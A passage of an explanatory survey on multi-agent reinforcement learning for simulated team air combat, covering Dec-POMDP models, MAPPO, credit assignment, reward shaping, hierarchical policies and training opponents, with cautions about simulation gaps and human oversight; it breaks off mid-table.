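# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for team air combat: training against opponents, and what the evidence supports for military use

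## Air combat as a problem for learning machines

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several computer-controlled agents learn in a shared environment by trial and error, guided by rewards. In recent years researchers have used it to train teams of simulated fighter aircraft to fight other teams. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that turns what an aircraft observes into its next action. The policy is now almost always a neural network. University groups do much of the work, but defence agencies and manufacturers also take part, among them Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale fighter.

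### Near fights, far fights and teams

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) make the usual distinction between combat within visual range (WVR), where opponents are close enough to see each other, and combat beyond visual range (BVR), where they depend on long-range sensors and weapons.

Close and long-range fights pose rather different problems. In a close fight, each side knows roughly where the other is and which way it's pointing. Most of the difficulty lies in flying, because decisions come quickly and a small error in a turn can lose the advantage. At long range, a pilot knows about the opponent only through radar, warning receivers and data links, whose information may be noisy, late or missing. Different situations can look the same in the cockpit, so a good decision depends on remembering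 earlier sensor readings and guessing what has happened since. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) describe how information came to matter as much as speed and agility as radar, long-range missiles and networks moved opponents further apart.

Agents in papers labelled "BVR" don't always face this problem. Pierron and Lahire found that several studies built on WUKONG, a closed-source simulator of long-range combat, let every aircraft see its opponents perfectly and used radar only for lock-on and missile guidance. Other groups simulate a limited radar cone or add noise. The lack of realism is partly due to secrecy, because armed forces classify the performance of their sensors and open researchers can't reproduce it. What each agent can observe often matters more for judging a result than the distance at which the fight starts.

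Källström and Heintz point out in *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that pilots never fly alone, but in groups of at least two. The many studies of one aircraft against one are therefore a poor match for practice. A second aircraft adds sensors in a different place, and a data link lets each aircraft use what the other detects. The two can also divide the work, but they can both go after the same task or each leave it to the other.

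Adding aircraft makes team combat harder to learn. If each aircraft chooses among ten actions at each moment, a team of four has ten thousand joint options. The best choice for each aircraft also depends on what the other three will do, which keeps changing while all four are learning. Researchers usually model this situation as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which teammates share a goal but act separately on partial observations.

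### Reinforcement learning in one example

Källström and Heintz give a useful example without weapons. Two simulated aircraft start at random positions on the edge of a circle with a radius of 20 km and must visit three randomly placed points inside it as quickly as possible.

Each aircraft's controller is an *agent*. At every step it receives an *observation*: its own heading, the position and heading of the other aircraft, the locations of the points, and which points either aircraft has visited. It then chooses an *action*, which here is how hard to turn left or right. The *simulator* works out where everything will be one second later and sends back a new observation and a *reward*, which is a number. Reaching a point adds to the reward, and each second that passes subtracts a little. An *episode* is one run, from the random start until the aircraft have visited the last point or time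 runs out.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives after five steps adds 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, to the return, but the same reward after twenty steps adds only about 1.2. The closer γ is to 1, the more readily the agent will accept a lower reward now for a higher one later.

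Learning repeats two steps. First, the computer runs the current policy for many episodes, with some randomness in the actions so that the agent tries new things. The learning algorithm then changes the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Many algorithms also train a second network to estimate the *value* of a situation, meaning the return an agent can expect from there if it keeps to its current policy. These algorithms treat an action as good if the result was better than this estimate. In the methods that dominate this field, the algorithm learns only from the results of the agent's actions and is never given the equations of flight.

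The two aircraft get no direct reward for splitting up to visit different points. Källström and Heintz penalised both agents for every passing second, hoping this would push them to cooperate, but only the experiment can show whether a pair learns to divide the work. The aircraft must also first learn to reach the points. A visit requires coming within a kilometre of a point, which an untrained aircraft turning at random in so large a circle will seldom do, so it gets almost no useful feedback. Researchers call such rewards sparse. Källström and Heintz addressed this with *curriculum learning*, starting training in a small circle, where chance visits are common, and enlarging it in stages. They judged the approach promising.

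Training took 50,000 episodes of at most 300 seconds each, or up to 174 days of simulated flying, for a task with two aircraft, three stationary points and no opponents. No one could do this with real aircraft, because it would cost too much and because the policy has to make mistakes in order to learn from them.

A policy trained in a simulator learns whatever increases its return there, so if the simulated aircraft turns a little too tightly, or its radar never fails, the policy will come to rely on that. Researchers call the resulting difference in behaviour between simulator and real vehicle the simulation-to-reality gap, and Pierron and Lahire list transfer to real aircraft among the field's persistent challenges. The reward also causes problems, because the algorithm optimises it as written, even where that differs from what its designers intended.

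### From pursuit games to neural networks

The mathematics of the subject goes back at least to 1951, when Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, posed a problem about a driver trying to run down a pedestrian. The car is much faster than the pedestrian but can't turn as sharply. The problem is to find the starting positions from which the driver can guarantee a hit, and those from which the pedestrian can guarantee never being hit. Problems like this, in which two sides with opposed aims move continuously according to equations of motion, are called differential games, and Isaacs worked out their formal definition in *Differential Games II* (1954). In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, he studied a related problem, in which a marksman's target manoeuvres to make its future position hard to predict. He argued that solving it required game theory, because the best way to aim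 and the best way to dodge depend on each other.

A solution to a game like the driver's puzzle is guaranteed to work against every possible opponent, however clever. Finding one requires writing down the full equations and solving them, which is often intractable for realistic aircraft with many variables and incomplete information.

NASA had built a simulator at its Langley centre in which two pilots, each inside a 40-foot sphere with a projected view of the sky, could fly against each other. It wanted a computer opponent that would behave consistently from one experiment to the next. *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) described the result. The program fitted a curve to the opponent's recent path and extended it to predict where the opponent would be shortly. It also predicted where its own aircraft would be under each of several trial manoeuvres.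 It then scored each manoeuvre using a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the opponent in front of me?" and "Can I see the opponent?", and flew the one with the highest score.

People wrote all of those questions. Each question had a weight, but the weights were usually all set to one, and nobody had systematically looked for the best values. Despite "adaptive" in its name, the program didn't learn from its fights.

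The program still did well against two experienced opponents. In December 1973 a Navy pilot with some 150 missions over Vietnam in the F-4 flew 15 engagements against it, with both sides flying simulated F-4s. The program won nine, lost four and drew two. Five days later it recorded ten wins, three losses and a draw against a NASA engineer who had probably flown more of these simulated fights in that aircraft than anyone else. A "win" meant only that one side held a favourable position for longer than the other. Five of the Navy pilot's engagements were short because his simulated aircraft went into a spin, and Burgin and colleagues regarded his first few as practice. In a later evaluation, *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, Hankins (1979) also reported that two versions of such a program competed extremely well against highly trained US fighter pilots.

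About fifty years ago, a computer could already beat a skilled pilot one-on-one in a simulator without machine learning. In the later AlphaDogfight Trials, a learned agent defeated a US Air Force pilot in simulated close combat. Such a win is a real achievement, but given the earlier result, it is weaker evidence of a new kind of capability than it sounds.

Learning methods entered air combat research gradually. Dynamic programming, a technique from the 1950s, finds a good policy by calculating the value of every situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Two aircraft can have far too many combinations of position, heading and speed to list, so *approximate* dynamic programming estimates values for a sample of situations and fits a function to cover the rest. McGrew, How and colleagues (2010) used it for a fight between two aircraft in level flight at fixed speed, and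 gave the learning side a slight performance advantage. Their method worked without hand-coded tactics, although they credited much of its success to careful human choices about which features of the situation to use and how to shape the reward. They also flew the policy on very small aircraft in an indoor laboratory at MIT.

In his thesis on this work, McGrew reported as a strength that the algorithm could learn to exploit an opponent's manoeuvring strategy. That is useful if you will meet the same opponent, but it falls far short of Isaacs's guarantee. A policy tuned to one opponent's habits may do badly against an opponent with different habits, and much of the research on teams since then has tried to address this problem.

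After 2017 the number of papers rose quickly. Pierron and Lahire counted the entries in Google Scholar whose titles contain both "air combat" and "reinforcement learning":

| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 3 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 23 | 32 | 48 | 38 |

This measure is crude because it misses any paper that uses a word like "dogfight" instead, and the drop in 2024 is hard to interpret. The literature is still small, with 170 titles in eight years, and only a minority of it deals with teams. Of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate, 12 train only a single aircraft and just six train teams at long range.

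### Three uses with different demands

Researchers give three main reasons for doing this work. Burgin and colleagues had already given two of them in 1975, when they suggested using their program to train pilots and to develop new manoeuvres.

Training pilots is the most modest use. Real aircraft are expensive to fly, airspace is restricted, and aircraft that resemble an adversary's are scarce, so air forces would like simulated opponents good enough to practise against. Källström and Heintz interviewed experienced pilots and identified three ways learning could help. Instructors could specify what they want an opponent to do and have it learn how, which would save a lot of programming. Stronger opponents could challenge experienced pilots and perhaps expose flaws in human tactics. Opponents could also adjust to the trainee's level. These aims call for different designs. An opponent that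 follows a particular doctrine needs detailed rewards that specify the doctrine, while one meant to surprise people needs sparse rewards that leave it free to find its own tactics.

A simulated opponent can make a mistake without hurting anyone, but a trainee may learn to exploit a quirk of the software and carry the habit into a real aircraft. A training opponent therefore has to behave like a human pilot, even when the trainee does something odd. Its strength matters less, and an opponent that wins by flying in ways no human could may teach very little.

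Selmonaj and colleagues, two of whom work for Armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement agency, train teams for a different purpose. They want to explore which courses of action succeed in a given scenario, at low cost and in what they call a "safe-to-fail" setting. Failure in the simulation is safe, but a planner may act on the results. Their model keeps every aircraft at a constant altitude and gives the agents perfect information. This is reasonable for studying coordination, but a plan might win only because the model leaves out changes in altitude. Using the results for planning mostly requires scepticism, from people who can inspect why a plan worked and who test it in other simulators and against other opponents before changing anything. Partly for this reason, Selmonaj and colleagues separate a high-level "commander" policy from the policies that fly the aircraft, so that analysts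 can examine each level separately.

The remaining use is to control uncrewed aircraft. Pierron and Lahire cite the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which they say aims to deploy more than a thousand autonomous drones alongside crewed fighters. They call its principles of cooperation closely related to MARL, but this similarity doesn't establish that the aircraft run learned policies, or which functions such policies would control.

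When a learned policy flies a real aircraft, a mistake at flying speed may endanger other aircraft and people on the ground before anyone notices it. The policy has to stay within safe limits in situations it never met in training, including when a sensor fails or a data link drops out. A backup has to be able to take over, and a person has to be able to direct or stop the policy. If the aircraft carries weapons, the law of armed conflict applies to what it does. A simulated training opponent doesn't face these requirements in the same form, even if it uses the same network, so success in that role can't replace the evidence needed for flight.

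## How a team is modelled and how it learns

Before an algorithm can train a team, someone has to specify what the aircraft can observe, what they can do, what happens as a result and what counts as success. The standard model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

A threat is about to appear on the left or the right, with equal probability. Two aircraft each carry a sensor that reports the correct side 80% of the time, and the sensors err independently. Each aircraft turns once, left or right. The team scores 1 if both turn toward the threat, and 0 otherwise.

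### The parts of a Dec-POMDP

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model by the parts below. The last column shows what each part is for the two aircraft.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The members of the team | Two aircraft |
| States S, with starting probabilities b₀ | Every condition the simulated world can be in | Threat on the left or right, half each |
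| Actions Aᵢ | What agent i can do; one action from each agent makes a joint action **a** | Turn left, turn right |
| Transition function T(s, **a**, s′) | The probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′ | Not needed, as the episode ends after one turn |
| Observations Oᵢ | What agent i can receive | "Left", "right" |
| Observation function | The probability of each combination of observations | Both correct 0.64, exactly one correct 0.32, both wrong 0.04 |
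| Reward R(s, **a**) | One number for the whole team | 1 or 0 |
| Horizon H and discount γ | The number of steps, and the weight on later rewards | One step, no discounting |

In air combat, the state includes every aircraft's position, speed and other such variables. The simulator serves as the transition function, which nobody writes out as a table.

Each agent has a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which gives the probability of each action aᵢ after a history hᵢ. The history is everything that this agent has observed and done so far. A *joint policy* π is a set of such policies, one per agent, and the team's objective is to find the joint policy with the highest expected return:

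V(π) = E[ R(s₀, **a**₀) + γR(s₁, **a**₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(s_H₋₁, **a**_H₋₁) ]

The symbol E means the average over the randomness in the start, the transitions, the sensors and the policies. The first aircraft's policy cannot depend on what only the second has observed, unless a data link delivers that information as part of the first aircraft's own observations.

Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. Air combat researchers often use such policies anyway. Two recent examples are ACE-MAPPO, from *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Liu and Gao, 2026), and the system in *DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Omitting memory does no harm if the latest observation contains everything relevant, but that is a strong assumption for long-range combat.

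### What it costs to act separately

If each aircraft follows its own sensor, both turn the correct way 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). No other pair of rules does better. If both always turn left, they succeed 50% of the time. If one follows its sensor while the other always turns left, they succeed 40% of the time.

If the two aircraft share their readings, both follow them when they agree, which gives the same 64% as before. The readings conflict 32% of the time. The evidence is then evenly balanced, so the best the pair can do is pick a side together and be correct half the time. That adds 16 percentage points, for a total of 80%.

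A single sensor is also correct 80% of the time, so the second reading adds no information the pair can use. They would do equally well if both followed the first aircraft's reading and ignored the other. The whole improvement comes from both aircraft turning the same way. The gap is wider with three aircraft, which succeed 51% of the time when they act separately and 90% of the time when they follow the majority of their shared readings.

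The sharing pair also needs a convention for conflicting readings, such as "follow the first aircraft". A second pair, trained separately, might settle on "follow the second aircraft" and do equally well. But if one aircraft from each pair flew together, they would act on different readings whenever the readings conflicted, and their success rate would drop back to 64%. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) recommends pairing agents from independent training runs for this reason, since each run's own score can't show the problem.

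How much a team should rely on its sensors also depends on the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán works through a similar problem, in which two rescuers with 80%-accurate signals score 10 if both choose the correct door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If choosing different doors scores −2, their best policy is to follow their signals, which averages 5.36. If it scores −20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best policy is for both to ignore their signals and always go to the same door. A team that appears to ignore its sensors may therefore have learned correctly.

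### Why exact planning is out of reach

In such a small example, anyone can check all the policies by hand. But the number of policies grows very fast with the number of steps, because a policy has to specify an action for every possible history. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories over three steps, which gives 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Two agents have 128² = 16,384 joint policies. Over ten steps, each agent has 1,023 possible histories, and the number of joint policies has more than 600 digits.

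Some methods are more efficient than listing every policy, but the problem remains hard. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given total reward is *NEXP-complete* for two or more agents and episodes with fewer steps than the model has states. (The proof is about a decade older than this version of the paper.) NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in its class. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the worst case, the time probably grows doubly exponentially, as an exponential of an exponential. By comparison, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time for a single agent that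 observes the full state. For a single agent with partial observations, known exact methods take exponential time.

The proof converts a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to fill a square grid with tiles when only certain types may sit next to each other. In the team task, the environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, one binary digit at a time. Neither agent knows which square the other received. Each agent then chooses a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two choices couldn't belong to the same valid tiling. The agents can avoid ever losing a point only by agreeing on one complete tiling beforehand. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the environment needs only 40 steps to reveal both positions, but each policy must contain a tile choice for each of more than a million squares.

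A lone agent can keep a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, instead of storing its whole history. Garrido-Merchán explains that this isn't enough for a team, because an agent has to predict its teammate's action to predict what happens next. That action depends on the teammate's history, which the agent hasn't seen. The teammate has the same problem predicting the agent's action.

Solving a Dec-POMDP is so hard because each agent must act on its own observations alone. Bernstein and colleagues showed that, for three or more agents, the problem stays NEXP-complete even if their combined observations would reveal the exact state. If every agent can observe the full state, however, planning becomes an ordinary single-agent problem over joint actions. Studies that give every aircraft perfect information about its opponents, including several built on the WUKONG simulator, therefore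 avoid much of the difficulty that the Dec-POMDP is meant to describe.

The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and learning methods often find good policies without solving the problem exactly. But they don't guarantee how good those policies are. You can't tell from a high win rate against some opponent how much better the best possible team would have done.

### Where the opponent fits

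The table has no row for the enemy. If the opponent's policy is fixed, researchers can treat it as part of the environment, as they would the wind. Let μ(b | s) be the probability that the opposing team takes action b in state s, and let W be the simulator's own rule for what follows when both sides have acted. The team's transition function is then

T(s, **a**, s′) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · W(s, **a**, b, s′),

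which averages over whatever the opponent might do. Garrido-Merchán proves this for a single learner among fixed agents, and the same sum works for a team. If the opponent has a memory, the state has to include that memory, which the team usually can't observe. A fixed mixture of opponents fits too, with the identity of the current opponent as another hidden part of the state.

Changing the opponent changes T, so strictly it changes the Dec-POMDP. The best joint policy against a given opponent is called a *best response* to that opponent, and it carries no guarantee against any other. In one of Garrido-Merchán's small two-player games, a policy earns 6.71 against a particular weak opponent, although the most that any policy can guarantee against every opponent is 4.74. The 6.71 is specific to that pairing and doesn't measure the strength of either policy.

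If the opponent is learning too, μ changes during training, and no single T describes the task. The appropriate model is then a *partially observable stochastic game*, which generalises the Dec-POMDP by giving each agent its own reward function Rᵢ. Selmonaj and colleagues call this model a partially observable Markov game. When all agents share one reward, there is a best joint policy, at least in principle, but when rewards are opposed, researchers look for an *equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. How to choose opponents during training, for instance by self-play or from a pool of stored policies, is a separate subject.

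Air combat papers don't always distinguish between a Dec-POMDP, which under the strict definition gives teammates one shared reward, and a game, in which their rewards can differ. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both say they use a Dec-POMDP but give each aircraft its own reward. In Liu and colleagues' version, a shared term covers victory, defeat and losses, while individual terms depend on each aircraft's position and the threats to it. Pierron and Lahire allow for both cases by describing the agents' rewards as "possibly equal". When teammates' rewards differ, an aircraft might increase its own reward by improving its position in a way that harms the team, and "the optimal joint policy" no longer has an obvious meaning.

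### Training together, acting apart

A learning teammate, like a learning opponent, can make what an agent has learned out of date by changing its own behaviour. Suppose the first aircraft finds that turning left works well because the second currently tends to turn left. A thousand episodes later, the second may have changed its habits. This problem occurs in *independent learning*, where each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

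The opposite approach is to train one controller for the whole team. No aircraft then has to learn while its teammates' behaviour keeps changing, but the controller has to choose among all combinations of the aircraft's actions, and in flight it would need fast and reliable communication with every aircraft.

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is a compromise that takes advantage of the simulator, which already holds the full state and every aircraft's observations and actions. CTDE methods use this information to update the policies during training, but each policy receives only the information its aircraft would have in use. After training, each aircraft keeps its own policy, and the developers can discard everything else used in training.

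Most often the extra information goes into a *centralised critic*. Researchers call a network that estimates value a critic, and the policy networks *actors*. The critic is centralised because it receives information from the whole team. It still estimates how well the team will do with its separate policies, and not how well a single controller could do. After each step, the algorithm compares what happened with what the critic had predicted:

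A = r + γV(**h**′) − V(**h**)

Here r is the team's reward for the step, and V(**h**) and V(**h**′) are the critic's estimates before and after it, based on all the agents' histories. A estimates the *advantage* of the joint action. If the critic's estimate rises from 5 to 6 over a step with no reward, and γ is 0.9, the advantage is 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 0.4. The actions went better than expected, so the algorithm makes them more likely.

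Amato argues that, under partial observability, it is a mistake to give the critic the true state of the simulated world instead of the histories. In one example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and agents can open a door or listen for a noisy clue about where the tiger is. After hearing the same clue ten times, they are in a much better position than at the start because they can choose a door with confidence. But the tiger hasn't moved, so the state is the same, and a critic that receives only the state must give both situations the same value. Training then gives the agents no reason to listen. A critic that receives both the state and the histories avoids this flaw, and Amato reports that it often performs best.

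The same flaw could affect an aircraft that has to manoeuvre to improve its radar picture. Li and colleagues write their critic as a function of the state alone. State-only critics can still work well when agents observe nearly everything, so the importance of the flaw depends on the simulator's sensors.

CTDE has less of an advantage over independent learning than its popularity suggests. Amato notes that, under mild assumptions, centralised and decentralised critics lead to the same policy updates on average, and in experiments they often perform similarly. A centralised critic has less trouble with teammates' changing behaviour, but its estimates add noise to the updates, and it can be hard to train with many agents.

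Liu and colleagues state that their aircraft act on local information alone, but in their equations both the role policy and the action policy receive a summary of the global state. If the software matches the equations, the trained aircraft would need a communication link to supply that summary.

### How MAPPO changes a policy

MAPPO is the CTDE method that appears most often in this report, and Pierron and Lahire describe it as one of the most reliable and widely used baselines. It addresses the problem that advantages come from episodes flown with the old policy, so they become a poor guide if the new policy differs too much. One large update based on a few lucky episodes can undo a lot of earlier learning.

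For each agent, MAPPO therefore adjusts the policy to maximise a *clipped* objective:

L(θ) = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ], where ρ = π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | hᵢ)

- θ stands for the weights of the policy network, which are what training changes.
- E is the average over the recorded steps.
- π_old is the policy that flew those episodes, and π_θ is the policy under adjustment.
- ρ (rho) is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It starts at 1.
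- A is the advantage, which says whether the action turned out better or worse than expected.
- ε (epsilon) is a small positive number that sets how much change is acceptable.
- clip replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Suppose that the old policy chose an action 10% of the time, the advantage was positive, and ε is 0.2. The objective rises as the new policy makes the action more likely, until its probability reaches 12%. Above 12%, the clipped term applies and the objective stays flat, so training on this sample does not push the probability higher. If the advantage was negative, lowering the probability raises the objective only until it reaches 8%.

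The minimum in the formula preserves the incentive to correct changes in the wrong direction. If an update for some other situation has pushed the probability of a good action down to 5%, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so raising the probability again still improves the objective. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but does not strictly prevent them, because every action's probability depends on the same network weights.

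In practice, Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both estimate the advantage over many steps. If δₜ is the one-step advantage defined above, they use

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead to look. At 0, the estimate depends heavily on the critic's accuracy. Close to 1, it relies mostly on the rewards that actually followed, so the critic's errors affect it less, but it varies more from episode to episode.

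Both groups also use one policy network for all their aircraft, so each aircraft's experience helps train the others. The aircraft can still behave differently because their observations differ. Selmonaj and colleagues, whose teams mix two types of aircraft, share policies only within each type.

### Who earned the reward?

A shared reward measures how well the team did, but not how much each member contributed. If three aircraft fly well and the team wins, a pointless turn by the fourth looks good too. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. MAPPO does little to address it directly. In a strict Dec-POMDP, every agent gets the same advantage, so the pointless turn loses its apparent value only over many episodes, as it occurs about as often in losses as in wins.

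A more direct approach is to ask what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. The older method of *difference rewards* gives each agent the team's reward minus the reward that the team would have received without it. COMA, a method from 2018, estimates a similar comparison with a critic:

Aᵢ = Q(**h**, **a**) − Σ_a′ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(**h**, a′, **a**₋ᵢ)

Q(**h**, **a**) is the expected return after joint action **a**, and **a**₋ᵢ is the actions of all agents except i. The sum is the average return over all the actions agent i could have taken, with its teammates' actions held fixed.

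In the two-aircraft example, suppose the threat is on the left, the first aircraft turns left, the second turns right, and the team scores 0. Suppose also that the critic's estimates match the true payoffs and that each policy chooses either turn with equal probability. The team would have scored 0 whichever way the first aircraft turned, so that aircraft's advantage is 0 and its policy doesn't change. If the second aircraft had turned left, the team would have scored 1. The average score over its two possible turns is therefore 0.5, and its advantage is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Only the aircraft that turned the wrong way gets a negative advantage, whereas MAPPO's shared advantage would have given both the same negative number. Even so, Amato reports that newer methods tend to outperform COMA, so better credit assignment doesn't guarantee better performance.

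*Value decomposition* takes another route. These methods learn a value function Qᵢ for each agent, based only on that agent's history, and combine them into an estimate for the team. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add them up:

Q(**h**, **a**) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Training fits the sum to the team's returns. The separate functions don't have to be accurate forecasts as long as their sum is. Because the total is a sum, each agent can choose the action with its own highest Qᵢ, and together these choices form the joint action with the highest total. For four aircraft with ten actions each, this means comparing forty values instead of ten thousand.

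QMIX replaces the sum with a small *mixing network*, a more flexible function that can also take the state into account. The only restriction is that raising any agent's Qᵢ can never lower the team's value. Each agent's highest-valued action is therefore still part of the team's highest-valued joint action. The mixing network is needed only in training.

### A game that a team can get wrong

Two partners each choose one of three actions. The team gets 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise.

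| | Partner: first | Partner: second | Partner: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Second** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Third** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows that both agents should take the first choice. But an agent that learns by trial and error starts with a partner that is also choosing at random. Against such a partner, the first choice averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3, or about −5.3, while the second and third each average (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. The agent therefore learns to avoid the first choice, and so does its partner. As each takes it less often, its average payoff for the other falls further. They end up with 0 and stay there, because if either switched alone, they would get −12.

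The first choice is better once the partner takes it more than 37.5% of the time, which is not much above the 33.3% for a random partner. Small differences in the starting policies or in how the agents explore can therefore determine whether a team finds the best solution, which is one reason to want results from several training runs.

Garrido-Merchán describes the same effect, known as *relative overgeneralisation*, in a game with three stable outcomes worth 10, 6 and 4. Learners that respond to a randomly exploring partner settle on the outcome worth 4. More generally, every optimal joint policy is an equilibrium, but other equilibria can be worse by any amount.

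Value decomposition doesn't solve the problem. If every cell of the table is equally common in the training data, VDN's best fit values the first pair of choices at about −6.2, when the true value is 8. QMIX can't represent the table either. It requires each agent's choices to keep the same ranking whatever the partner does, but here the first choice is better than the second if the partner takes the first, and worse if it doesn't. A central critic doesn't necessarily help. It can learn that the first pair is worth 8, but each actor's update still averages over the partner's current behaviour, and that average is −5.3.

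Any plan that succeeds only if everyone commits, and fails badly if someone doesn't, has the same structure as this table. Several methods make the good outcome more likely, but none guarantees it in a large task with neural networks. Some make agents optimistic, for example by raising their estimates quickly after good results and lowering them slowly after bad ones, so that failures a partner may have caused count for less. A weighted version of QMIX gives more importance to joint actions that look promising. QPLEX, a more flexible successor to QMIX, can in principle represent tables like this one.

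### Adding hints to the reward

The simplest reward for air combat is a single number at the end for a win or a loss. This reward is sparse, and it doesn't show which of several hundred earlier decisions mattered. Li and colleagues say that relying on it alone often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable, although they also cite earlier work by Piao and colleagues, who trained long-range policies on results alone.

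Most researchers use *reward shaping*, which adds smaller, more frequent rewards for things they expect to lead to a win. Li et al. and Liu et al. both reward an aircraft for a favourable position relative to an opponent and penalise it when a threat is close.

Shaping speeds up learning, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 10 and holding a good position earns 0.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that finishes at once gets 10, while one that holds its position for 300 steps gets about 19. The algorithm will therefore learn to hold its position instead of finishing the task, because that is the best policy under this reward.

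A designer can give hints without this side effect by assigning each state a score Φ(s) and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, so that the agent gains reward when the score improves and loses it when the score falls. In the discounted sum over an episode, all the intermediate scores cancel. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on the starting state and so can't change which policy is best. This guarantee doesn't cover the positional rewards in these two papers, because they reward the agent for being in a good position at each step, not for improving it. The resulting policies may still be good, but a high return could partly reflect the hints, so win rates need to be reported separately.

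Reward shaping poses an extra problem in a team because individual hints give teammates different incentives. Omissions from the reward also matter, especially for safety.

### Policies in layers

An aircraft that makes a decision every second makes 300 in a five-minute episode. Some are small flight corrections and others determine what the aircraft is trying to do, and it's hard to learn both from the same reward. A *hierarchical policy* separates them. An upper policy periodically chooses a goal, a role or a type of behaviour, and a lower policy carries it out step by step. If the upper policy decides every ten seconds, it makes only 30 decisions in the same episode, so it's easier to connect each one with its result.

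Selmonaj and colleagues use a formal version of this idea, in which the upper policy selects among *options*. An option consists of the states in which it can start, the policy it follows, and a rule for when it ends. The researchers first train four low-level policies, one for fighting and one for escaping for each of the two types of aircraft. They then keep these fixed while the commander policy learns which one to use and when. If the low-level policies kept changing, the same command would have different effects at different points in training, and the commander would have to adapt to another source of change.

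Liu and colleagues train both levels at once. The upper policy assigns each aircraft a role and can change it only at fixed intervals, which stops the aircraft from switching back and forth. The lower policy selects from a short list of manoeuvre commands, and a conventional autopilot carries them out. Only the two policies are learned, so they don't have to learn how to keep an aircraft in the air.

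A hierarchy makes a team's behaviour easier to inspect and lets developers reuse a low-level policy in a new task. But the upper policy can only choose among the low-level policies available. If none of them handles a situation well, even a perfect upper policy will do badly in it. A poorly chosen list of roles also limits the team, because it can't learn a division of labour that falls outside that list.

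A hierarchy also doesn't solve the problem of aircraft having separate information. A single commander that directs the whole team needs a link to collect observations and send commands. If each aircraft instead runs its own copy of the upper policy on its own observations, the copies can assign incompatible tasks, as happened with the two aircraft whose sensors conflicted.

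## How opponents are chosen in training

A team's best joint policy depends on its opponents, so the choice of training opponents largely determines what the team learns. The simplest option is a single fixed opponent. Researchers developed a series of alternatives, mostly because each simpler scheme failed in a recognisable way.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

In image recognition, "adversarial training" means training a classifier on pictures altered slightly to fool it. Small, well-chosen changes to a policy's inputs can also make it act badly. Training a policy on disturbed inputs is *perturbation training*.

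An attacker often can't alter those numbers directly (Czempin and Gleave, 2022, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*), but an opponent in the same environment can change what the learner observes by moving. "Adversarial training" can therefore also mean training against opponents that act to win, and from here on it has only that meaning. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase this way for a method that generates opponents that are hard for the learner to exploit.

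A policy can be robust to perturbations but not to unfamiliar opponents, or the reverse. Perturbation training might teach a team to cope with noisy position reports, but the team could still lose to an opponent whose tactics are new to it, even if it tracks that opponent perfectly. Similarly, a team trained against clever opponents may never have flown with a failed sensor. A claim of "adversarial robustness" therefore means little without knowing what kind of adversary the researchers used.

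### Three policies in a cycle

Suppose a contest between two equal sides allows only three policies, A, B and C. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. There are no draws, and each policy wins half its matches against a copy of itself.

| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Best opponent's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
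| A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 70% (C) | 20 points |
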